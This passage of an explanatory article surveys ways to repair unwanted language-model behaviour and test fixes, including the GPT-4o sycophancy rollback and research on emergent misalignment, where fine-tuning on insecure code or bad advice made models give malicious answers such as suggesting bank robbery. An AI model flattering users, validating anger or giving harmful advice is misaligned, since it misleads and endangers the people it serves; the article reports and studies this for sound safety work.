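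OpenAI reports no regression from this line, but it doesn't say whether it looked for one or how well the line worked. It published a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who like goblins, so anyone can test the effect of removing it. The ban seems less risky than Claude Code's length limit, because programmers seldom need Codex to mention goblins. OpenAI also hasn't published results for a model trained from the start on the corrected data. Those would show whether the filter removed the habit and whether it made the model worse at anything else, such as writing fantasy stories.

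### The GPT-4o rollback

A year earlier, OpenAI had used a prompt change as a stopgap for a more serious fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

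The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had offered the simpler explanation that the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

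Before the release, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours.

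The system prompt may also have been part of the cause. Willison published a comparison of the prompts before and after the change. The old one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the conversation, much like the instruction that xAI later blamed for Grok's posts. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the model had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's two posts focus on the training and give no figures that would separate its effect from the prompt's.

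### Why training spreads

Fine-tuning proceeds in small steps. At each step, a program measures how poorly the model predicts the wanted reply, a number called the loss. It then works out the gradient, a list that shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction. The same step also changes the loss on every other text:

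change in the other text's loss ≈ −η(g₁ · g₂)

Here g₁ is the gradient for the training example, g₂ the gradient for the other text, and η the step size. Suppose a model has only two weights, η is 0.01 and g₁ is (3, 4). The step then changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). If g₂ is (2, 0), the other text's loss falls by 0.06, so the model becomes more likely to write that text without being trained on it. If g₂ is (−4, 3), at right angles to g₁, the loss stays about the same.

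Replies that share a style or subject tend to depend on the same weights, so their gradients overlap. If the maker of the airline's model trained it to avoid lists, the model would probably also write fewer lists for other customers. The maker could avoid affecting other customers by training a separate LoRA add-on for the airline, but this could still change replies to the airline's other requests.

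### Emergent misalignment

Training one behaviour sometimes changes others that seem unrelated. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance.

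Researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong ones, and a company is more likely to overlook subtle errors in its training data.

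To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after training. Of 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest seemed to represent a toxic persona. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. This suggests that the examples of bad advice strengthened a persona the model already represented, one that gives bad advice on every subject.

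The explanation is disputed. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread depends on how closely a request resembles the training data. They took 822 real chatbot prompts that could receive a harmful answer and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After training, answers to closer prompts tended to be more harmful. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training. They chose the best layer for each combination, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger.

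Misalignment was also about half as common on average when Li and colleagues presented the same training content as code instead of advice. They found no such relation to distance in models told to play an evil character, and take this as evidence against the persona explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends that explanation, arguing that the relevant directions can be extracted from a model before any fine-tuning.

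The two accounts may be partly compatible. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven, and that a model's activations before training could predict which questions would be affected. But it also found that training shifted the activations in similar directions on the training prompts and the evaluation questions.

If ordinary repairs also cause the most side effects on requests similar to the training examples, a team should test those requests first, and could identify them before training. Nobody seems to have checked whether this holds when the target is a harmless behaviour such as using bulleted lists.

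It is also uncertain whether the damage can be reversed. Wang and colleagues reported that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick recovery at first, but it was largely due to a difference in response length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

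Most makers don't train on bad advice, so results from good data are more relevant to a repair. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on good answers in four fields and then asked it general questions. Harmful replies stayed rare, at 1.3% or less, but incoherent replies rose from 1.1% to 10.7% after training on code, 9.6% after security and 5.5% after law. They did not increase after training on medicine. Good examples therefore did not guarantee that other replies stayed coherent, though each figure comes from a single run with 24 questions, graded by a language model.

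### Staying close to the old model

One way to limit the spread is to penalise any departure from the original model. The penalised loss is:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model

KL divergence measures how much the retrained model's predictions differ from the original's, and is zero if they are identical. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty has little effect when the wanted reply was already plausible. Suppose the model must choose between two tokens and λ is 0.1. If the original model gave the wanted token a 20% chance, the total loss is lowest when the retrained model gives it over 99.9%. If the original chance was one in a million, the total loss is lowest at just under 70%, and the model would produce five such tokens in a row only about 15% of the time. Replacing a list with a paragraph is plausible from the start, so the penalty should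 allow the airline's fix.

Another way is to mix ordinary examples into the training data, so that a change that spoils ordinary replies raises the loss. Kaczér and colleagues tried random examples, and also examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than a normal model did, since these oppose misalignment most strongly. They left out refusals, because these had led to more incoherent replies.

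They tested these methods by training Qwen 2.5 7B on bad answers in the same four fields. The bad answers stand in for whatever narrow behaviour a customer wants to teach, so a good method should let the model learn them and still answer general questions normally. The table gives percentages of replies, averaged over the four fields. Its last two methods are explained below.

| Training | Bad answers in the field | Harmful answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions |
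|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.7 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 19.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5% random examples | 35.5 | 2.2 | 18.5 |
| 5% chosen examples | 36.3 | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| Persona vector | 22.8 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 34.6 | 11.5 | 14.0 |

The KL penalty kept general replies almost as coherent as before, but the model learned only about half as much of the narrow behaviour. The chosen examples preserved the narrow behaviour and removed about 95% of the harmful answers, though many replies were still incoherent. Kaczér and colleagues prefer the chosen examples, but a company that cared more about coherence could reasonably choose the penalty.

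Training with the penalty failed when the new task contradicted what the model knew. On algebra problems that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic signs, the model scored 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning but at most 1% after training with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, where it scored 45% with the penalty and 42% without.

The penalty adds almost no compute to training, and mixing in 5% more data adds about 5%. Stopping training earlier is a simpler precaution. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recommends it partly because it also works for customers who fine-tune a closed model through its maker's API.

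### Blocking an unwanted trait during training

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy. The vector for malice is the mean activation over replies written under an "evil" system prompt minus the mean over replies written under a helpful one. Besides ordinary steering, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards.

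This works because training changes the weights only as much as fitting the examples requires. Suppose a set of bad examples is easiest to predict when the activations extend 5 units along the "evil" direction, and in the original model they extend 0. Ordinary training would change the weights to supply the 5 units. If the added vector already supplies them, the weights need little change in that direction. When the maker removes the vector, the activations return to about 0.

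*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) added a fixed vector after the 20th of Qwen 2.5 7B's 28 layers and trained only a LoRA add-on. A run on 4,681 examples took about 15 minutes on one data-centre chip.

In the tests by Kaczér and colleagues, the persona vector cut harmful answers the most, and general replies stayed fairly coherent. But it interfered with the narrow behaviour in three of the four fields. In reinforcement learning, ordinary training raised a small model's score on school arithmetic from 66% to 91%, but with the vector added the score stayed at 66%, or fell to 38% at a higher strength. The vector may have spoiled the model's own attempts, which it learns from in this kind of training.

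*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the original research favoured adding the vector during training because the model kept its abilities, but did not test whether the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests, a known side effect of steering during a reply.

An inoculation prompt applies the same idea in words. The system prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, and the maker removes this request before deployment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes this as easier to use than steering because only the prompt changes. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, it reduced misalignment from about 20% to 3% on GPT-4.1 mini but removed less than half of it on Qwen 2.5 7B.

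The goblins suggest a reason to be cautious about inoculation, which relies on a behaviour staying tied to the prompt that asked for it in training. OpenAI's reward encouraged goblins under the Nerdy prompt, which asked for playfulness, but they also appeared without that prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the Nerdy prompt never mentioned creatures, and a prompt that explicitly asked for them might have better confined the habit to that prompt.

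Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), from 2025, takes the opposite approach to the persona vector by removing the unwanted direction during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the steps. Researchers first fine-tune the model normally and compare its activations before and after. They break the difference into its main directions, or into SAE features, and inspect these to decide which represent the unwanted concept. Then they start again from the original model and erase those directions from the residual stream throughout training. Anything the weights add along an erased direction is removed before it reaches the next layer, so strengthening it cannot reduce the loss. After training, the model runs without the erasure.

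CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its inventors tested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* objects that CAFT requires access to the weights and someone to find and interpret the features for each model. CAFT was less effective against a different problem, the biases that narrow training leaves in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used it to erase five directions, which shrank the biases modestly but left a substantial part in every model. Training one model on fewer examples reduced the biases considerably, but the model also learned the material less well.

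Persona vectors and CAFT both need the right direction. When Li and colleagues took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment became more common. They removed the direction after training rather than blocking it during training, but the result suggests a direction found with one dataset may be the wrong one to block when training on another. Both methods also require someone to name the unwanted trait in advance, and probably no one at OpenAI would have anticipated goblins.

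### Editing the weights directly

Other methods calculate a change to a few weights instead of running ordinary training. Much of the early work on such edits was about correcting facts. MINT, an early method for repairing other failures, changed a single neuron per failure. In *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) question its assumption that each piece of knowledge belongs to one neuron. They add that changing any weight can affect the model's existing abilities and undo earlier repairs.

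Their own method, STAR, repairs models that write computer code. For each token the model gets wrong, it looks for neurons that were strongly active and whose weights would have the most effect on the error. It then calculates a change W to the weights that moves the model's internal vector away from the wrong token and towards the right one:

v · W = s

Here v is the list of neuron activations at the moment of the error, and s is the desired shift. The smallest W that solves this equation also has a predictable side effect. On another text, where the neurons' activations are u, the edit produces this shift:

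u · W = (u · v)/(v · v) × s

Suppose the text being corrected has activations v = (2, 1, 0) and another text has activations u = (1, 0, 3). Then u · v is 2 and v · v is 5, so the other text receives 40% of a correction it didn't need. A text whose activations are at right angles to v receives none. A weight edit is therefore partly confined to similar texts without any detector, but nobody chooses which texts count as similar.

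Besides success on the repaired errors, Gu and colleagues measure generalisation (whether the repair works on new examples of the same kind) and specificity (whether it leaves unrelated tokens alone). They report that STAR balances the two considerably better than MINT or ordinary training. On one set of programming tasks, STAR improved CodeLlama 7B's share of exactly correct answers by 4.0% to 12.4%. All the tests were on code, where each token is right or wrong. A habit such as answering in lists has no single wrong token to correct, although the first bullet might serve as one.

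### Training only the circuit behind the error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, first look for the part of the model that produces an error and then train only that part. They call it a circuit, and build it from individual rows of the weight matrices in the model's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time). The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of questions and separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Another language model corrects each wrong answer with as few changes as possible.
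2. Search for a small set of rows that, when switched off, make the corrected answers more likely without disturbing the right ones.
3. Refine the set by reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each question with the rows off, and the search favours sets that lead to better answers.
4. Switch rows back on wherever this makes no difference.
5. Train only the remaining rows on the corrected answers and freeze everything else.

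The tests of RESCUE used school arithmetic and medical questions, with Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The final circuits contained about 1.5% of the available rows. The table shows percentages before and after the repair. The repair set consists mostly of questions the model had got wrong, the public test contains other questions of the same kind, and the last column averages eight tests of other abilities.

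| Repair | Repair set | Public test | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0 → 53.5 | 80 → 91 | 66.63 → 66.63 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 6 → 75.5 | 73 → 77 | 62.38 → 61.25 |
| Qwen, medicine | 3 → 78.5 | 59 → 60 | 66.63 → 66.75 |
| Llama, medicine | 0 → 81 | 59 → 59 | 62.38 → 59.75 |

The medical repairs hardly changed the score on other medical questions, although they look successful on the repair set. The repair-set score apparently includes the three-quarters of the questions that were used for training. A model that had only memorised those would score 75%, so scores of 78.5% and 81% are weak evidence that the models had become better at medicine.

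The arithmetic repair carried over to new questions, especially in Qwen, but some of that gain may have had little to do with the arithmetic circuit. Repairing Qwen's medical errors also raised its arithmetic score from 80% to 86%, over half the improvement from the arithmetic repair itself. Perhaps both repairs taught the model to set out its answers in a way that suited the test.

An experiment with narrower errors gives better evidence that the circuits matter. Liu and colleagues made sets of 100 problems that shared one mistake, such as mishandling an average after dropping the lowest score. Switching off the circuit, without any training, raised Qwen's accuracy on these sets from 0–4% to 76–94%. Random circuits of the same size, put through the same search, averaged at most 13.5% in the four cases tested. But in Qwen, at least, much of the repair depended on the wording. When the researchers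 reworded the problems, switching off the original circuits raised Qwen's accuracy by only 15 points on average, compared with 46 for Llama.

Liu and colleagues report that RESCUE kept an average of 99.4% of the original models' performance on the eight other tests across 20 repairs, 14 of which dealt with a single pattern of mistake. The four broader repairs in the table kept about 98.5%, and the worst of them, Llama's medical repair, kept 95.8%. Averaging over eight tests also hides losses on individual tests. Llama's score on multi-step arithmetic fell from 73% to 68% after the arithmetic repair, and to 67% after five repairs in a row.

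Ordinary LoRA training did much worse on Llama, where training meant to repair arithmetic lowered the arithmetic score from 73% to 50%. On Qwen it came close to RESCUE, scoring 88% on arithmetic and averaging slightly higher on the other tests. LoRA also did worse than a good prompt on the larger model in SteerScope, so its side effects seem to depend heavily on the model and the training run.

All eight tests ask questions with a correct answer, about science, common sense, everyday physical situations, popular misconceptions and mathematics. A model could score the same as before even if it compared every bug to a goblin, or had begun to flatter its users, ignore half of a long system prompt or refuse reasonable requests. None of the tests measures social behaviour or moral judgement, where Siu and colleagues found large side effects from steering.

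## How should a team choose a fix and test it before release?

Training a circuit, as Liu and colleagues did, requires the model's weights, which the airline has never had. As an API customer, it can change only its prompt and check the finished replies, so it can't use some fixes, whatever their side effects.

### What providers offered in late 2026

Some providers let customers retrain a closed model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version and runs it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the schedule for ending its version of this service. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed it to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers can no longer start new training jobs.

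Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run only as long as their base models do, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that only GPT-4.1 and its variants supported supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies). If that is right, a fix trained in the first days of January 2027 will last less than two weeks unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity.

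Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers fine-tuning through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models, and the model on offer was Anthropic's smallest. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku in mid-2026, along with several of Amazon's own models. An airline using a current Claude model would therefore probably have to rely on its prompt and output checks. Google also offers managed tuning of its Gemini models, according to the software company Tessl (2026).

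Steering is harder to get as a hosted service. Goodfire used to sell access to Ember, an API for steering Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B through their features, but has since deprecated it. Ember could apply an edit conditionally, for instance by turning up a refusal feature when it detected a jailbreak. In *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, Goodfire invites anyone interested in its newer platform, Silico, to contact the company. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can use all four kinds of fix without anyone's permission.

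### What each fix costs

The times in this table are rough estimates and leave out testing, which can take longer than building the fix.

| | Prompt line | Output check | Steering | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The prompt | Finished replies | Activations, usually through the weights | The weights, or a provider's training service |
| Time to ship | Minutes | Hours to days | Days to weeks | Days to weeks |
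| Set-up cost | Almost none | A short program or a judge's instructions | Examples, a search for layer and strength, perhaps an SAE | Examples and a training run |
| Extra cost per request | A few dozen input tokens | Little for code, more for a judge or retries | Up to 16% slower generation in the tests described earlier | Little or none |
| To undo it | Delete the line | Switch off the program | Set the strength to zero | Detach the add-on or restore the old weights |
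| When the model is replaced | Retest and perhaps reword | Retest, but usually keep the code | Find new directions, layers and thresholds | Train again |

A prompt line costs very little to run. If the airline handles 10,000 requests a day, a 25-token line adds 250,000 input tokens a day, which costs 50 cents at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens.

The cost of an output check depends on who or what does it. Commey gives approximate prices for grading 1,000 replies in a test: one cent for an exact match by code, $10 to $50 for a language model, and over $1,000 for people. At the same rates, checking every live reply would cost the airline ten cents a day with code and $100 to $500 a day with a language model. A probe on the model's activations would be cheaper than a language model, by 10 to 500 times according to Goodfire, which sells such probes. However, a probe needs the same access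 to the model as steering does.

Computing is often the smaller part of the cost of setting up steering. Tilde Research needed nine hours on an A100 chip to train Sieve's SAEs, which would cost about $18 at an assumed $2 an hour. Finding the right settings can take much more work. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes how Ramp, a financial software company, built an internal steering tool. Ramp found Qwen 2.5 7B too unstable, moved to Gemma 3 27B, and then tested 1,280 configurations to choose the layers and strengths. Its tool had to handle many concepts, so a single repair might need a shorter search.

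Ostermann and colleagues rate steering with a difference of means as needing little computing and data, and steering with SAE features as needing a lot of both. They also rate all forms of steering as more specific than prompting, meaning that less of the effect spills over into other behaviour. SteerScope's comparison of steering with a good prompt contradicts the rating for specificity when edits are always on.

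Retraining can be quick once the examples exist. *Shifting the Gradient* reports LoRA runs of about 15 minutes each. But a trained fix works only with the model it was trained on, and hosted models don't last long. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 will each have lasted about 16 months. Customers with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano had to stop using it by 23 October 2026. OpenAI recommended the ordinary GPT-5.4 nano as a replacement, but has since announced that it will shut that model down on 1 April 2027. A customer who followed the recommendation would have to test a new model twice in about five months, and would lose the trained fix at the first switch.

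### Testing a change, step by step

A prompt line takes minutes to write and can take weeks to test properly. The steps are much the same for the other fixes.

1. Build a test set for the target. The airline would collect requests where a list can come up, including some that produced one, and count the failures with and without the fix. It should set some requests aside until the end, because a wording polished on the same 50 requests may work only on those.
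2. Build a broad set for everything else. This should contain ordinary conversations, checks on the other nineteen instructions, and harmless requests that resemble the failing ones. Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change, and at least 100 for a new application. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, adds risks that a team might overlook, such as advice outside the product's purpose and leaks of private data.
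3. Ablate the lines. The team removes the new line from the full prompt, and also adds it alone to the old prompt, because two changes may do harm only together. Removing each of the older lines in turn may reveal one that conflicts with the new line or that nobody needs any more.
4. Repeat the tests on every model that will receive the change. Commey's generic rules helped one model with cited answers and badly hurt the other.
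5. Release the change to a small share of users, and compare them with the rest before going further.
6. Write the rollback rule before the release. It should name the measurements, the size of fall that triggers a reversal, and a person who can order one. People who have worked for weeks on a fix can easily explain away a bad number once they have seen it.

The team should also keep its prompts and tests in its own files and record which model and prompt produced each result. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for the stored prompts and evaluation platform it hosted for customers.

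### What Anthropic changed

In April 2026, after removing the length limit that had hurt Claude Code, Anthropic announced tighter controls on the tool's system prompt. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change and keep testing the effect of removing individual lines. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It also added guidance to the instructions Claude Code reads when working on Anthropic's own code, so that a line meant for one model reaches only that model.

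Changes that might make the model less capable also go through a broader set of evaluations, a gradual rollout, and a "soak period", during which a change runs for a while before wider release. Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the same version of Claude Code as the public. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, had made the bug that erased the model's reasoning hard to reproduce.

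Broad evaluations have the best evidence behind them, because a broader set exposed the problem with the length limit. Restricting the limit to Opus 4.7 would have spared users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It is less clear that a soak period would have helped. Anthropic says complaints about Claude Code were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and a 3% loss would be even harder to notice among a small group of users. The company has not published the length of its soak periods, the stages of its rollouts, or how large a drop would make it reverse a change.

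### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the airline's assistant handles 80% of the broad test set correctly, and the airline wants to know whether a new line has lowered this to 77%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the 5% level), and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size (80% power). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation before an evaluation. If each version runs on its own independent tasks, the usual formula is:

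tasks per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For success rates of 0.80 and 0.77, the team needs about 2,900 tasks per version.

Much of that number is needed because some tasks are harder than others, so one version may draw an easier set by luck. Running both versions on the same tasks removes this source of noise. Only tasks where the results differ then say anything about the change:

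tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

Here b is the share of tasks that only the old version gets right, and c is the share that only the new version gets right. In every row of this table, the success rate falls from 80% to 77%.

| Only the old version is right | Only the new version is right | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18.4% | 15.4% | 2,900 |
| 10% | 7% | 1,500 |
| 6% | 3% | 780 |
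| 3% | 0% | 250 |

In the top row, the two versions agree no more often than they would by chance, so testing both on the same tasks has no advantage. Adding a single line to a prompt usually leaves most results unchanged, so it belongs nearer the bottom row. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it makes a test more sensitive without more model runs.

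The target behaviour needs far fewer test requests than the broad set, because the airline is looking for a large improvement in the first and a small harm in the second. Under the first formula, detecting a fall in forbidden lists from 30% to 5% takes about 32 requests per version. A team can therefore easily collect convincing evidence that a fix works but almost none about whether it broke anything else.

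Commey suggests starting with 100 test cases. If each version gets different cases, a team using that many has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 18 percentage points. If both versions get the same cases and 9% of results change, the team could detect a fall of about 8 points. A test of this size would catch a drop like Qwen's, from 26 cited answers to 9, but would usually miss a drop of three points.

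### Noise that the formula leaves out

These calculations treat every task as independent. Five rewordings of 600 questions are not 3,000 independent tasks, because a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. The same is true of repeated runs of one question. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, reports that allowing for repeated runs can more than triple the margin of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats each question and all its rewordings as one unit.

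The same work cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The standard error measures how much a result is likely to vary by chance. If a team's standard error is half what it should be, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time will give them about 33% of the time.

A team can measure the noise in its test results by running the unchanged system twice and comparing the runs as it would compare the old and new versions. Any difference must be due to chance. If the two runs differ by two points, a two-point drop after a prompt change is weak evidence that the change made the system worse.

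A team that finds no significant fall may have run too few tests to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance the largest difference they would treat as negligible. If the airline can tolerate a loss of three points, it should release the line only when the whole confidence interval for the change lies above −3. An interval from −2.4 to +1.4 would pass, but one from −4 to +3 would fail because it includes losses greater than three points, even though it is also consistent with no change.

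### Many behaviours, many false alarms

The more behaviours a team tests, the more likely one will seem to get worse by chance. Even if the fix has no side effects, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm.

One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. Running each of the 20 tests at 0.25% lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. But each test then needs more tasks to stay as sensitive, and the paired example that needed 780 tasks would need about 1,480.

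The team could instead rerun only the tests that raised an alarm, using new tasks. A false alarm has at most a 5% chance of recurring, so the chance that any of the 20 tests raises a false alarm in both rounds is again about 5%. This takes less testing because most tests run only once. But a real fall must also show up twice, which cuts the chance of catching it from 80% to 64%. Where a mistake would be serious, such as wrong advice about carrying medicines, the airline might prefer to investigate every alarm and accept some wasted work.

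If the fix is a steering edit, forecasts like those of Ong and colleagues could suggest which behaviours to test most thoroughly.

### Choosing which tests to rerun

Running thousands of tasks after every change is expensive, especially when each one involves a programming agent working for many steps. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, try to find the damaged areas from a small sample. Their test system was mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a language model repair reported faults in software, and they used 500 such faults as tasks. The method works as follows:

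1. Run the old version on every task and record what the agent does, such as how it moves between exploring the code, editing it and testing it.
2. Divide the tasks into groups in which the agent behaved similarly and nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Most groups had between 5 and 19 tasks.
3. Run the new version on one to four tasks from each group.
4. Predict from these results which groups have got worse, using a classifier trained on earlier changes, and rank them so that developers examine those first.

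Muse and colleagues tried it on two changes of model and two changes of prompt that mini-swe-agent's developers had actually made.

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, first change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Prompt, second change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
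| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |

The first prompt change mostly concerned how the agent should submit finished work. It renamed a command and told the agent to submit only after finishing all its reading, editing and testing. The agent then solved 29 fewer of the 500 tasks. The second change replaced a strict text format for commands with ordinary tool calls. It greatly improved the overall score, but scores fell in a fifth of the groups.

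Some of those groups may have got worse only by chance. Muse and colleagues counted a group as worse if even one more of its tasks failed, and they had formed the groups so that the old version succeeded or failed at nearly all the tasks in each. A group in which every task succeeded cannot improve, and a single unlucky run is enough for it to count as worse.

Each ranking's score measures how quickly a developer working down the list would find the damaged groups. CASPER scored 7.7% to 49.5% better than a random order. The gain was 8% to 34% with one task per group, or about a tenth of all tasks, and 37% to 46% with four per group. These gains may be overstated, because a random order should average about 0.5 on this measure, but the paper's random baseline scored only 0.40 to 0.45. The paper compares CASPER's ranking only with random order, so a simpler rule, such as ranking groups by the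 number of new failures, might do as well.

The airline has little use for the full method. Its assistant writes short replies, so running several hundred test conversations costs little, and CASPER's signals come from a programming agent's logs. But reporting results by group would help any team. The airline could score refunds, rebooking, baggage and each language separately, as long as it allows for the extra false alarms that come with more comparisons.

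### Watching the release

Tests written in advance will miss some kinds of request. Suppose the airline handles 10,000 conversations a day and uses the new prompt in 5% of them. Normally 10% of conversations end with the customer asking for a human agent, and the airline wants to detect a rise to 12%. With the other 95% of conversations still on the old prompt for comparison, it needs about 2,200 on the new one, which takes four to five days.

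The airline should therefore set a date for the decision. If it checks the figures every morning and reacts to the first bad one, it is more likely to reverse the change because of chance variation. A separate rule can cover emergencies, for example by requiring an immediate rollback if the assistant promises a refund it isn't allowed to give. The code that looks for lists in the test set can also run on live replies to show whether the benefit is as large as in testing.

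A team should be able to undo a fix before it does much harm. Deleting a prompt line or switching off an edit takes moments if the team has kept that option open. Restoring an earlier model takes longer, and for GPT-4o it took about a day.

### A worked decision

To fix its failing instruction, the airline collects 200 requests where a list could come up and runs them with several versions of its prompt. These results are invented.

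| Prompt | Replies with a forbidden list |
|---|---|
| All twenty instructions | 30% |
| Only the ban on lists | 3% |
| All except "let customers compare flights at a glance" | 6% |
| All except any one of the other eighteen | 27–32% |

The model can follow the ban on lists, and no other line makes much difference, so the cause is the ban's conflict with the line about comparing flights. Another reminder about lists would not resolve that conflict. The airline replaces both lines with one that asks the assistant to describe each alternative flight in its own sentence, starting with the departure time. Forbidden lists fall to 7%, and the broad tests show no loss beyond the airline's limit.

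For the remaining 7%, the airline adds an output check. If a reply contains a list, the program requests a second reply, and if that also contains a list, the program turns the list into sentences. Lists can come up in only a tenth of requests, so resampling adds less than 1% to the text the model writes. The airline has not needed the model's weights or the provider's help.

If the model had broken the ban 28% of the time even when the ban was its only instruction, rewording the prompt would be unlikely to solve the problem, and the team would have to rely mainly on the output check. That would still be acceptable, since the program would ask for a second reply to only about 3% of requests.

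Suppose instead that the fault was a curt tone with upset customers. Code can't recognise curtness reliably, and having a language model read every reply would be slow and fairly expensive. The airline should first try adding a line about tone to the system prompt, only in conversations that a detector flags as complaints. A conditional edit is worth trying if that line doesn't work, the curtness appears only partway through replies, and the airline runs an open model or has a provider willing to install the edit. The edit would also be useful if customers saw each word as the model wrote it, because an output check would come too late. The airline must first check that the edit's detector doesn't mistake short, polite replies to ordinary questions for curt ones, which it could easily do.

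Retraining makes most sense for the model's maker. If the same fault appears for thousands of customers, with or without a system prompt, one training run could save them all from adding a line to their prompts. The maker can also return to the old weights and test far more behaviours than an airline can. A customer should consider retraining only if the fault affects a large share of requests, good examples are plentiful, and the model will stay available long enough to justify the work. OpenAI's customers will lose this option in January 2027.

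Some faults are better left alone. If a harmless oddity appears in 0.2% of replies, a fix is worthwhile only if it makes fewer than 0.2% of all replies worse. To be 95% confident of that, the airline would have to compare about 1,500 pairs of replies, one with the fix and one without, and find no pair in which the fix made the reply worse.
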